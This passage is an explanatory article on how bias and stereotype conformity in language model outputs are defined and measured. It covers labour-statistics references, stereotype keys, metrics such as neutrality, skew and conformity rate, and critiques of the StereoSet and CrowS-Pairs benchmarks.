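# Bias and Stereotype Conformity in Language Model Outputs: How Each Is Measured

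## What bias, stereotypes and stereotype conformity mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large body of human writing. Much of that text is about people, such as story characters, job candidates and typical customers. Researchers who study how models portray social groups measure two properties that are easy to confuse. *Bias* is a systematic departure of the outputs from a stated reference, such as an even split between men and women. *Stereotype conformity* is the degree to which the outputs follow a social stereotype.

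Suppose a model writes 100 short stories about an engineer, and in 80 of them the engineer is a woman. Measured against an even split (parity), the stories are biased toward women by 30 percentage points. Measured against the American workforce, the gap is about 61 points, because women hold 19.3% of jobs in architecture and engineering, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Household Data Annual Averages* for 2025. But the stereotype is that engineers are men, so only 20 of the stories agree with it, and the other 80 are *counter-stereotypical*, meaning that they go against it. A report that said only that the model "is biased on gender and occupation" would be correct, but most readers would probably assume that the engineers in the stories were mostly men.

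### One prompt, many possible answers

The example uses 100 stories because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. At each step in writing a story, the model computes a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The engineer may therefore be Maria in one story and James in the next. The model's response to a prompt is a distribution over possible answers, and one story reveals very little about it.

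Researchers can sometimes read the distribution directly. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) gave models openings such as "accountant is", then compared the total probability of male next words, such as "he" and "his", with the total for female ones. The probabilities for a single word don't show who a longer text is about, so for those they generated 30 or 64 texts per job and task, depending on the model, and counted the results. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran one story prompt for each of 106 occupations in 75 separate sessions, so that no story could influence the next, which produced 7,950 stories per model. Software guessed each main character's gender from the name and was right 98.77% of the time on 3,000 stories that the researchers had labelled by hand.

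A share counted from a sample of stories has sampling error. If a share *p* comes from *n* stories, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 80 women in 100 stories, that is 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the model's underlying share runs from about 72% to 88%. With the same share in 30 stories, the interval runs from about 66% to 94%. That still excludes an even split, but the interval around a 60% share in 30 stories would include it. The share also depends on the model's settings, especially the "temperature", which controls how often the software picks a less probable word. Chen and colleagues left the settings at their defaults because most users do.

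The distribution also depends on how the developer trained the model. The model first learns to predict the next word of raw text, and *post-training* then shapes how it answers. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. These steps may well change which characters appear in a story. Chen and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, a model from before heavy post-training was common. 82.0% of GPT-2 XL's stories had a man as the lead, while the newer models leaned toward women. Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the difference, which is plausible, though models so many years apart also differ in their training text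 and much else.

### What the outputs are compared with

Measuring bias means comparing a model's outputs with a reference. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) sort references into two kinds. An "ideal" reference is a target that people choose, such as equal treatment of all groups. An "empirical" reference comes from observed data.

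The observed data for jobs are usually US labour statistics. Every year the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a table listing the number of people employed in each of hundreds of occupations and the percentages who are women, White, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino. In 2025 women made up 47.1% of all employed people, 87.3% of registered nurses and 42.9% of lawyers.

The table is less tidy than it looks when a researcher tries to match it to a prompt. It has no single row for "engineers", which is why the example above borrows the figure for architecture and engineering as a whole. Civil engineers would give 21.8% and mechanical engineers 11.2%. Writers and authors share one row, though people may picture the two differently. Very small occupations, such as mathematicians, have no percentages at all. (The 2025 figures also average only eleven months, because a government shutdown stopped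 the October survey.)

Labour statistics record who holds a job, but not who people think holds it or who ought to. Wang and colleagues therefore treat real-world figures as a descriptive baseline, and warn that these figures may reflect existing inequities that a model should not reproduce.

### Stereotypes and the stereotype key

In social psychology, a stereotype is a widely shared belief about what members of a social group are like or do. A stereotype can be flattering, such as "Asians are good at math." It can also be accurate, such as the belief that American engineers are mostly men. Research on accuracy is mixed, with stereotypes about nationalities often inaccurate and stereotypes about gender more accurate.

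A stereotype can do harm even when it is flattering or accurate. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, point to older psychological work in which people's expectations steered an interaction until the other person behaved as expected. Their definition is narrower than the usual one. They count only overgeneralisations that most of a society endorses, and they write each as four parts: a target group, a relation, an attribute, and the community that holds the belief. One of their examples has Bengalis as the target, "eat" as the relation, "rice and fish every day" as the attribute and the United States as the community. Researchers most easily forget the community. A belief that is common in one country may be unknown in another, so stereotypes collected from American raters may not be stereotypes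 elsewhere.

An *anti-stereotype*, in the same paper, is an overgeneralisation that a society never expects about a group, such as "football players are weak". It need not be the exact opposite of the stereotype. If people think of a group as poor, "wise" can be an anti-stereotype as well as "rich". A single story about a woman engineer is counter-stereotypical but not an anti-stereotype in this sense, because it is not a generalisation about women or engineers. Many papers on bias, including Lum and colleagues', use "anti-stereotypical" for such outputs too.

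To measure how closely outputs match a stereotype, a researcher needs a *stereotype key*, a list of which answer counts as stereotypical for each item. For occupations, the key marks each job as male-typed or female-typed. These keys come from several sources.

- Human ratings. Chen and colleagues used ratings that Kennison and Trofe published in 2003, on a scale where 1 means no association with men and 7 a complete one. They converted a rating *r* to a percentage as (*r* − 1)/6, so that a 5.5 becomes 75% male.
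- Labour statistics. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of students who wrote with a model's help, codes a job as female-typed if at least 60% of its workers are women, male-typed if at least 60% are men, and neutral otherwise. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset that includes AI-generated portraits of workers, goes by whichever gender is in the majority.
- Annotators. No labour table lists beliefs about sexual orientation, so Shejole and Bhattacharyya had people check the anti-stereotypes about LGBTQ+ groups in their dataset.

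The choice of key can decide the result. Men are 57.1% of American lawyers. Under the majority rule, "lawyer" is male-typed, so 70 male lawyers in 100 stories show conformity. Under the 60% rule, the job is neutral, and the same stories are not evidence for or against conformity. A deeper problem is that keys from labour statistics test whether stories match the workforce's gender majority, not whether they match people's beliefs. The two coincide for nurses and engineers but need not for other jobs.

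Once a key exists, we measure conformity by counting the outputs that agree with it. The engineer stories have a *conformity rate* of 20%. Papers use different names for this quantity. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports a "Stereotype Score", *Contaminated Collaboration* and *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* use "stereotype congruence", and Lum and colleagues call their version "stereotype". The number depends on the task as well as the model. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.910 when it makes decisions about people and 0.156 when it judges how plausible answers are.

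### Four senses of "bias"

The word "bias" is in worse shape, because here the same name covers different quantities.

In the broadest sense, bias means departure from neutrality. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) define it this way in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, and they include departures in either direction, toward disliking something or toward preferring it. This definition still requires a choice of what counts as neutral. Lum and colleagues use an even split between men and women in every job. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) uses an equal share for each group of pronouns that it considers.

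Bias can also mean departure from real demographics, which Wang and colleagues call "deviation bias". They asked four models to invent profiles of people, with the person's gender, race or age either stated or implied by a name. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini made the person politically liberal 99.8% of the time when the name suggested a man and every time when it suggested a woman. These rates are far above the share of liberals in the American population, but they are almost the same for men and women.

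In a third sense, bias is unequal treatment of groups, so that comparison matters. When the prompt stated the gender, another model in the study, Command R+, made 70% of men conservative but only 18% of women. An older definition of bias in computer systems, which Wang and colleagues quote, adds the moral condition that the system must "systematically and unfairly discriminate". An invented person's politics is not obviously unfair to anybody. Wang and colleagues use the term "stereotype bias" for consistent links between a group and a trait, which can be confusing because their test does not check those links against a key of existing stereotypes. A model that made every member of one ethnic group a chess player would show stereotype bias in their sense even if no such stereotype existed.

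Finally, some psychologists use "bias" for stereotypical association itself. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this usage in the first footnote of *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, and add that disciplines differ over the word. In one of their prompts, a married couple, Julia and Ben, run a workshop on weddings and a workshop on management, and the model has to suggest who leads which. Giving management to Ben counts as biased. Because bias here means conformity to a stereotype, a model that kept giving management to Julia would score as biased in reverse, as would the one with 80 women engineers.

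All of these senses are valid, but readers need to know which one a paper is using, and in 2020 they often couldn't tell. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that papers on the same task often used the word differently. They also examined which harms motivated each paper. These harms can be *allocational*, where a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, or *representational*, where it demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. By their count, 23 papers (16%) gave only a vague motive or none. Thirty papers named allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. By contrast, 50 papers named stereotyping as a motive and 58 proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

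Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom, and why. The newer papers above mostly say what they mean by bias, but they have made less progress on explaining harm. Lum and colleagues complained in 2024 that common benchmarks come with little justification of how the bias they measure would hurt anyone. The claim that outputs reinforce stereotypes in people's minds is causal, so it needs evidence about people.

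### When bias and conformity come apart

Once a reference and a key are fixed, outputs can be biased or unbiased, and they can conform to the stereotype or not. The table gives an invented example of each of the four combinations, using 100 stories about engineers and 100 about nurses. The workforce figures are 19 women per 100 engineers and 87 per 100 nurses.

| Pattern | Women among engineers | Women among nurses | Against parity | Against the workforce | Conformity rate |
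|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | 5 | 98 | biased | biased | 96.5% |
| Reversed | 80 | 30 | biased | biased | 25% |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | unbiased | biased | 50% |
| Workforce copy | 19 | 87 | biased | unbiased | 84% |

Real models supply rough counterparts. For outputs that are biased and conforming, *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined the fictional workers that four models invented for 41 occupations. Compared with labour statistics, the models had too many men among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians, and too many women among nurses and childcare workers. (They also had somewhat too many women overall, so the fit with the stereotype is not perfect.)

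Less often, outputs are biased but don't conform to a stereotype. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) compared what models associate with Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that grew up among young people of mixed backgrounds, and with another variety of Dutch. A score of zero meant no difference between the two. Most models' scores differed from zero in the stereotypical direction, but those of Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model, differed in the opposite direction on five of six attributes, probably because of its answers when the prompt told it to respond as a Straattaal speaker.

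Morehouse and colleagues describe a hiring test by Armstrong and colleagues (2024) in which a model gave equivalent scores to résumés of similar quality from men and women. These outputs are unbiased and show no stereotype conformity. The reference for each group is how the model treats the other group.

The remaining combination, outputs that are unbiased and conforming, is possible only when the reference itself leans toward the stereotype, as the workforce does. If each job is judged against parity, any lean toward the stereotype is a departure from 50% and so counts as bias. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on earlier models, reports that their links between gender and occupation were slightly *less* skewed than US labour statistics. Those outputs conform to the stereotype whichever reference is used. Someone who wants models to describe the workforce as it is could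 call them close to unbiased, or slightly wrong in the direction of equality, while someone who wants an even split would call them heavily biased.

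## Formulas for measuring bias and conformity

A study of occupations usually covers dozens of jobs, so researchers have to combine many gaps into one score. Most of these scores are plain averages, but they differ in which gap they average and in whether a lean toward men in one job can cancel a lean toward women in another.

### Neutrality, skew and stereotype

Lum and colleagues expressed three metrics from earlier work in a common notation. For each occupation, *p*ᵐ is the probability that the output is male and *p*ᶠ the probability that it is female, and the two add up to 1. *p*ˢ is the probability that the output agrees with the stereotype key, and *p*ᵃ the probability that it goes against the key. *p*ˢ therefore equals *p*ᵐ in a male-typed job and *p*ᶠ in a female-typed job. *O* is the number of occupations, and Σ is the sum over all of them.

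- Neutrality = (1/*O*) Σ |*p*ᵐ − *p*ᶠ|
- Skew = (1/*O*) Σ (*p*ᵐ − *p*ᶠ)
- Stereotype = (1/*O*) Σ (*p*ˢ − *p*ᵃ)

Neutrality runs from 0, when every job has gender parity, to 1, when every job is all male or all female, so a high score means that the model is not neutral. Skew runs from −1, when everyone is a woman, to 1, when everyone is a man. The stereotype metric also runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean conformity to stereotypes.

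The 100 engineer stories from the previous section have 20 men and 80 women, so the gap *p*ᵐ − *p*ᶠ is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Neutrality is 0.6 and skew is −0.6. The stereotype metric is also −0.6, because the key types engineering as male and most of the stories are about women. For a single job, the three scores always have the same size and can differ only in sign. When they are averaged over more than one job, they can also differ in size. The table adds 100 stories about nurses, 30 of them about women.

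| Occupation | *p*ᵐ | *p*ᶠ | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer (male-typed) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Nurse (female-typed) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Average | | | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

The skew adds signed values, so the male nurses cancel out most of the female engineers. This doesn't happen in the neutrality score, which uses absolute values, or in the stereotype score, which counts both as contrary to the stereotype.

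Lum and colleagues separately total the next-word probabilities of 11 male words and 11 female words, then rescale the two totals to sum to 1. The rescaling hides how rarely a model uses any of these words. Suppose that after "accountant is" the male words have a total probability of 0.2% and the female words 0.1%. Then *p*ᵐ is 0.67 and the gap is 0.33, even though 99.7% of next words would not be on either list.

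The mix of jobs also affects the stereotype score. Lum and colleagues used 20 jobs with mostly male workers and 20 with mostly female ones, from WinoBias, an older test of how software decides whom a pronoun refers to. On this list, a model that made everyone a man would score 0. On a list of 30 male-typed and 10 female-typed jobs, the same model would score 0.5, even though it treats every job the same. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), a study of stories in English, French and Chinese, uses ten male-associated and eight female-associated jobs, so the all-male model would score 0.11. This distortion is small, but averaging the male-typed and the female-typed jobs separately first easily avoids it.

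### Distance from a benchmark

Neutrality and skew take an even split as the reference. For any other reference, a researcher can subtract the benchmark's male share *b* from the model's male share in each job and average the results:

Mean signed deviation = (1/*O*) Σ (*p*ᵐ − *b*)

If *b* is 50% for every job, the mean signed deviation is half the skew. If *b* comes from workforce data, the share of men is 60.7 points too low in the engineer stories (20% against 80.7%) and 57.3 points too high in the nurse stories (70% against 12.7%). The average is −1.7 points, which looks like a near-perfect match even though the model got both jobs badly wrong. The mean signed deviation only shows whether there are too many men or too many women overall. Averaging the deviations without their signs gives 59 points, which describes the fit better.

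The benchmark can also be what people believe. To create such a benchmark, Chen and colleagues converted ratings on a 7-point scale into percentages. A rating of 5.5 for a job's association with men becomes 75%, but the person who gave it has not said that 75% of the job's workers are men. The exact size of a deviation from this kind of benchmark therefore means less than the size of a deviation from labour statistics.

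### Concentration

Some measures need no outside data, such as the top-group share, which is the share of outputs that go to the most common group or answer. Wang and colleagues analyzed the occupations of invented people in roughly this way because real occupational distributions were hard to obtain. Command R+ made 31.6% of the men financial analysts and 26.8% of the women social workers, the most common job it gave women.

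The top-group share ignores how the remaining outputs are spread. Entropy includes them:

*H* = −Σ *q* log₂ *q*

Here *q* is the share of each group, and the sum runs over all groups. With two genders, entropy is 1 bit for an even split, 0.72 bits for an 80–20 split, and 0 if everyone has the same gender. With four groups the maximum is 2 bits, so entropy should be divided by its maximum when comparing tests with different numbers of groups. An even split is still the implicit reference because entropy is highest when the shares are equal. Entropy is the same whether 80 of 100 stories are about women or 80 are about men, so a low value is evidence of uniformity but not of a stereotype.

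### A steady lean and variation across contexts

The direction of a model's bias can change with the wording of a sentence. *Prejudice and Volatility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024; later titled *Bias and Volatility*) gives an example in which BERT, an early language model, treats a stylist as probably male after "The stylist explained that" and as probably female after "The stylist confirmed that". An average of the two predictions might look neutral even though each prediction favors one gender.

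Liu and colleagues separate these two parts. For each context they compute

*s* = *p*/*p*\* − 1

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a gender and *p*\* is what an unbiased model would give, which is 0.5 if the context has no clue about gender. They call *s* a "stereotype", but there is no stereotype key in the formula. It measures bias against parity. With two genders, *s* for men works out to *p*ᵐ − *p*ᶠ, exactly the gap that Lum and colleagues use.

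The method then averages the gaps for each job in two ways. The "discrimination risk" is the average of the gaps' absolute values across contexts. The "prejudice risk" is the absolute value of the average gap, which measures the steady lean because opposite gaps cancel. The "volatility risk" is the discrimination risk minus the prejudice risk. Averaging each risk over all jobs gives the model's overall scores.

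Liu and colleagues illustrate these risks with two imaginary models and three contexts. The first model gives men a probability of 60% in every context, so each gap is 0.2. Its discrimination risk is therefore 0.2, all of it prejudice risk. The second model gives men probabilities of 50%, 35% and 65%, so its gaps are 0, −0.3 and 0.3. The average absolute gap is 0.2, so its discrimination risk is also 0.2, but all of it is volatility risk because the positive and negative gaps cancel out.

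Liu and colleagues applied the method to 12 models, using sentence patterns from Wikipedia. The steady lean made up more than 90% of the total risk in 11 of them and 77% in the other, ALBERT, a small model related to BERT. They conclude that systematic bias is the main cause of the risk. That may be right, but the formula makes this result more likely, because only contexts that flip the lean from one gender to the other add to the volatility risk. Gaps of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 vary a great deal, yet their volatility risk is zero because they all point the same way.

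This also complicates their finding about post-training. The chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 models had less prejudice risk and more volatility risk than the versions without post-training, and Liu and colleagues infer that post-training left the models "capricious". But a model whose average is near 50% will cross 50% more often when the wording changes, even if it is no more sensitive to wording than before. Training on toxic text and increasing model size raised prejudice risk and lowered volatility risk, which the same arithmetic could also explain.

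### Conformity rate and conformity ratio

Of the measures so far, only the stereotype metric uses a stereotype key. Every measure of conformity needs one. ("Conformity" has another meaning in research on language models, namely going along with a group. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) measures that by listing other participants' made-up answers in the prompt.)

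If *k* of *n* outputs agree with the key, the conformity rate is *k*/*n* and the conformity ratio is *k*/(*n* − *k*). The ratio equals the rate divided by one minus the rate, so the engineer stories' rate of 20% gives a ratio of 0.25, and the workforce copy's rate of 84% gives 5.25. When each job has the same number of outputs, the stereotype metric equals twice the rate minus one, so the 25% rate for the engineers and nurses in the table above gives −0.5.

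The idea of a conformity ratio appears in the literature, but the term doesn't seem to be used in this sense. The models in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) were three to six times more likely to choose a job that fits the stereotype of a person's gender. Read as conformity ratios, those figures correspond to rates of 75% to 86%. *Hire Me or Not?* (2024) uses "Confirmation" for how far a model's behaviour conforms to stereotypes.

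*AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of African stereotypes, reports a "Bias Preference Ratio" of 0.78 for one Llama model. Despite its name, this measure is a share of all pairs, so 0.78 is well above the neutral value of 0.5. Readers who mistake it for a conformity ratio, where the neutral value is 1, would wrongly conclude that the model leans against stereotypes.

Ratios also become unstable when few outputs go against the key. If 29 of 30 stories conform, the ratio is 29. If 28 conform, it is 14, and if all 30 conform, it is undefined. The rate changes much less, falling from 97% to 93% when the number of conforming stories drops from 29 to 28. Averaging ratios makes this worse. If nine jobs are evenly split and 29 of the tenth job's 30 stories conform, the average of the ten ratios is 3.8, while the ratio for all 300 stories together is 1.2. The same caution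 applies to ratios of men to women, which *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024) uses to rank occupations.

### Scores from sentence pairs

Two datasets from 2020, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, measure conformity by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence or to a matching alternative. The model does not generate any text.

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) hired crowdworkers in the United States to write the items. For each item, a worker took a term for a social group and supplied a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated association. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". Other items use follow-up sentences instead of single words. Five other crowdworkers then labelled each association, and Nadeem et al. kept the 83% of items for which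 at least three of the five agreed on the labels. The dataset has 16,995 items about 321 terms, covering gender, profession, race and religion.

The *stereotype score* for a term is the percentage of its items in which the model gives the stereotypical option a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. The overall score is the average over terms, and Nadeem and colleagues set the ideal at 50%. They combine it with a language modelling score, *lms*, the percentage of items in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one:

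*icat* = *lms* × min(*ss*, 100 − *ss*)/50

*ss* is the stereotype score. A model with an *lms* of 90 and an *ss* of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72. It would also get 72 with an *ss* of 40, so the combined score penalises a lean against stereotypes as heavily as a lean toward them.

The stereotype score is a conformity rate, but it counts items rather than outputs. If a model gave the stereotypical option 60% of the probability and the anti-stereotypical option 40% in every item, its stereotype score would be 100%, while only 60% of its sampled answers would conform. Because the overall score is an average, a model could reach the ideal 50% by always favouring the stereotypical option for half of the groups and the anti-stereotypical option for the rest.

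For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write pairs of sentences that differed in the group rather than the attribute. A worker wrote a sentence that expressed or violated a stereotype about a disadvantaged group in the United States, then copied the sentence, replacing that group with an advantaged one. For example, one sentence mentions a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other replaces "female" with "male". The workers wrote 2,000 pairs on nine subjects, including age, religion and disability. Nangia and colleagues kept a pair only if at least three of six people, including its writer, accepted it. After a final check for duplicates, 1,508 pairs remained.

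When two sentences mention different groups, one may be more probable just because its words are more common. For example, a sentence about John may be more probable than one about Shaniqua because more text mentions John. Nangia and colleagues therefore take the changed words as given and compare the probability of the words that both sentences share, such as "ran into" and "old football friend". The score is again a percentage of pairs, here those in which the shared words are more probable in the more stereotypical sentence, and the ideal is 50%. BERT scored 60.5%, and two of its successors scored 64.1% and 67.0%.

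This kind of scoring requires access to a model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models often don't provide. Lum and colleagues could not run their short test on GPT-4 for that reason, and Le Beux and colleagues tested only open models.

### Congruence with the workforce and rank correlation

The Stereotype Congruence Rate from *Contaminated Collaboration* reverses the usual set-up. The prompt describes a student of known gender, and the model or a human writer recommends a career. The rate is the share of essays that recommend a male-typed career to a man or a female-typed career to a woman. The study's 60% threshold leaves some jobs neutral, and essays that recommend those jobs count in the denominator but never as matches.

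The study calls it conservative to count neutral jobs as non-conforming. This lowers the rate, but it also means that 0.5 no longer indicates the absence of a lean. A model with neutral instructions recommended male-typed jobs to 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women, yet its rate was 0.351, which looks like a lean against stereotypes. The overall rate implies that only about 3% of the women got female-typed jobs, so about 30% got neutral ones. If the men's recommendations divided the same way, excluding neutral jobs would give a rate of 0.5. The same model with deliberately biased instructions had a rate of 0.740. The difference between the two rates is meaningful, but neither can be compared with a StereoSet score.

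Rank correlation needs no cut-off between typed and neutral jobs. A researcher ranks the jobs by how male people think they are, ranks them again by the share of men in the outputs, and compares the two orders. If *d* is the difference between a job's two ranks and *n* is the number of jobs, Spearman's rank correlation, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose raters order five jobs from most to least male as mechanic, engineer, lawyer, teacher, nurse, and the model's stories give the same order but with lawyer and teacher swapped. Those two jobs are each off by one rank, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they have no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

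This suits human ratings well, because a rating of 5.5 is clearly higher than a 4 even if it doesn't translate into a percentage. However, ρ does not measure the size of the gaps. A model with shares of men between 49% and 51% could have a perfect rank correlation with the raters, even though readers of its stories would not notice such small differences.

### Choices that move a conformity score

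A key that assigns each occupation a stereotyped gender may not cover every occupation. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, the image generator Midjourney drew women for 11 occupations when the prompt gave only the job's name. Seven of these have mostly female workers, and one, newscaster, has mostly male workers. The other three (model, florist and cheerleader) have no published figures because each has fewer than 50,000 workers. The conformity rate is 88% if these three are left out and 64% if they are counted as non-matches. Most people would readily call "cheerleader" female-typed, so human ratings would work better than labour statistics here. A single key may also not suit every language. *Beyond Surface Cues* uses one key for English, French and Chinese, which assumes that speakers of all three hold the same stereotypes about all 18 jobs.

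When neutral jobs never count as matches, lowering the threshold can raise the rate but not lower it, because some neutral jobs become typed. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, lowering the threshold from 60% to 55% raised the rate for one group of student essays from 0.714 to 0.786, while raising it to 65% left the rate unchanged. The group had the highest rate in the study at all three thresholds. Studies should routinely check whether their results hold at different thresholds.

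*Reading gender from text.* Lum and colleagues count a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns are male, and otherwise as female, so a tie counts as female. A story about a woman engineer could thus count as male if most of its gendered pronouns refer to her male boss. They drop texts without gendered pronouns, which removes characters referred to only as "they". The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* instead reports "he", "she" and "they" separately for male-typed and female-typed jobs. Gender can also be inferred from names, but some, such as Alex and Sam, are ambiguous.

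*Refusals.* *Redirected, Not Removed* divides the number of stereotypical choices by the number of prompts the model answered, and reports refusals separately. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 prompts and gives stereotypical answers to 8 of the other 10. Its score is 0.8, though only 8% of all the prompts led to a stereotype. Both figures are useful, so the refusal rate has to be reported with the score.

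*Sampling error.* The gap *p*ᵐ − *p*ᶠ has twice the standard error of the share itself. For a job with 20% men in 30 stories, the gap's standard error is about 0.15, so scores for single jobs are rough. Averaging over 40 jobs with 30 stories each reduces the standard error of the skew or the stereotype metric to at most 0.03.

Chance gaps in either direction raise the neutrality score, so even a perfectly even-handed model would score about 0.145 with 30 stories per job and about 0.10 with 64. This gives the models with 64 texts per job a slight advantage in Lum and colleagues' study.

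Scores from sentence pairs have sampling error as well. BERT's score for age is 55.2% on 87 pairs. If the pairs are a random sample of possible ones, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 66%, which includes an even split. Nangia and colleagues nevertheless write that all three of their models substantially favour stereotypes in every category.

### The 2021 audit of sentence pairs

More pairs would shrink the interval but would not correct for faulty pairs. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) checked StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two sets of pronoun tests, WinoBias and Winogender. Four researchers listed possible faults, then looked for them in all 120 Winogender tests and in 100 random tests from each of the other three sets.

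| Dataset | Tests without any fault | Tests with no fault or only basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, follow-up sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar decides | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, world knowledge decides | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic errors include typos, bad grammar and accidental differences between the two sentences. The right-hand column shows that careful proofreading would fix few of the pairs in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

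The item that gave the paper its title begins "I really like Norweigan salmon" and continues with an exchange student who stars either in art shows and plays or on the football team. StereoSet classifies the item under race, but it misspells "Norwegian", treats a nationality as a race and uses the word to describe a fish rather than people. A CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American one. Another says that Vince was either poor or rich, "so he had very little money", and a model could rate one version as more probable on logic alone. Other pairs swap names, such as Julius and Tom, as if each name stood for a racial group.

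Some faults are in the benchmarks' design. StereoSet changes the attribute, so it can test whether a model assigns a higher probability to mothers being caring than to mothers being mean. Blodgett and colleagues say the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than *fathers*, and testing for that requires changing the group. CrowS-Pairs changes the group, but the groups it compares are often mismatched. A partial search found "poor" replaced by "white" 18 times.

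The audit also questions the 50% ideal. Neither dataset gives a clear argument for it, and it has some odd implications. Some StereoSet "stereotypes" are facts, such as that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim, and a good model should give these a higher probability than the alternative. Other stereotypes are so demeaning that a model should give them a low probability whichever group they mention, but ranking two sentences does not show whether both are improbable. Neither dataset's method includes a test of statistical significance.

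It is unclear how much these faults undermine the published scores. The audit's standard is strict, since a single fault disqualifies a pair, and a figure of 3% from 100 pairs is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 8%. Some faults probably make models look *less* stereotyped than they are, because pairs that contain no real stereotype should pull the score toward 50%. Others may raise it. For example, English speakers rarely write "straight man" where "man" would do, so a model may assign a higher probability to the sentence about a gay man for reasons of style. Because the balance between these effects is unknown, a score of 60% on either dataset is weak evidence of how far a model conforms to stereotypes, and a small difference between two models is even weaker evidence.

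Later work has fixed parts of this. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) studied why gender stereotype benchmarks disagree. They suggest that the benchmarks measure different components of these stereotypes, and they rebalanced the data using categories from social psychology.

*AfriStereo* determines what counts as a stereotype differently. Le Beux and colleagues asked 107 volunteers from Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria to describe stereotypes in their own words, which produced 1,163 statements. Team members who had experience of these countries reviewed the statements. Every sentence pair has the same simple form, such as "Women are caring" and "Women are uncaring", which removes most of the unintended differences that the audit found. The paper also includes significance tests. However, the volunteers were mostly urban, and 68% were Nigerian.

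*AfriStereo* also keeps the 50% ideal but goes back to changing the attribute, so the problem of common and rare words returns. For example, "caring" is far more common than "uncaring". Where an attribute had no natural opposite, the team added "not", as in "Maasai are not warriors". This makes the sentence longer, and longer sentences usually have a lower total probability. Unless the scoring corrects for length, some of the measured preference for stereotypes may be a preference for shorter sentences.

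Recent papers still discuss the older datasets. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) counts the closely matched pairs in CrowS-Pairs as a major strength, but warns that short, isolated sentences miss bias that depends on context. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls StereoSet "expert-validated", although crowdworkers validated the dataset.

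## Why equal bias can go with high, low or no conformity

A neutrality score of 0.6 means that the shares of men and women differ by an average of 60 percentage points across jobs. A model can get this score by following every occupational stereotype, by reversing every one, or by making most characters women whatever their job. Neutrality depends only on the size of the gaps, while conformity also depends on their direction.

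### How the metrics are related

Lum and colleagues' three metrics are all calculated from the same gap for each job, *d* = *p*ᵐ − *p*ᶠ. If *s* is +1 for a male-typed job and −1 for a female-typed one, the stereotypical share minus the counter-stereotypical share is *s* × *d*. Neutrality is the average of |*d*|, skew is the average of *d*, and the stereotype score is the average of *s* × *d*.

Multiplying by *s* can change the sign of a gap but not its size. The stereotype score therefore can't exceed the neutrality score, and the two are equal only if every gap points in the stereotypical direction. If every gap points the other way, the stereotype score is the negative of the neutrality score.

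If every job has the same number of outputs, the stereotype score also equals twice the conformity rate minus one, because each job's conforming and non-conforming shares add up to 1 and differ by *s* × *d*. A model with neutrality *N* can therefore have any conformity rate from (1 − *N*)/2 to (1 + *N*)/2. A low neutrality score rules out strong conformity. For example, a score of 0.1 allows only rates between 45% and 55%. A high score is not evidence of strong conformity, since a score of 0.6 allows any rate from 20% to 80%.

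### Four models with the same neutrality score

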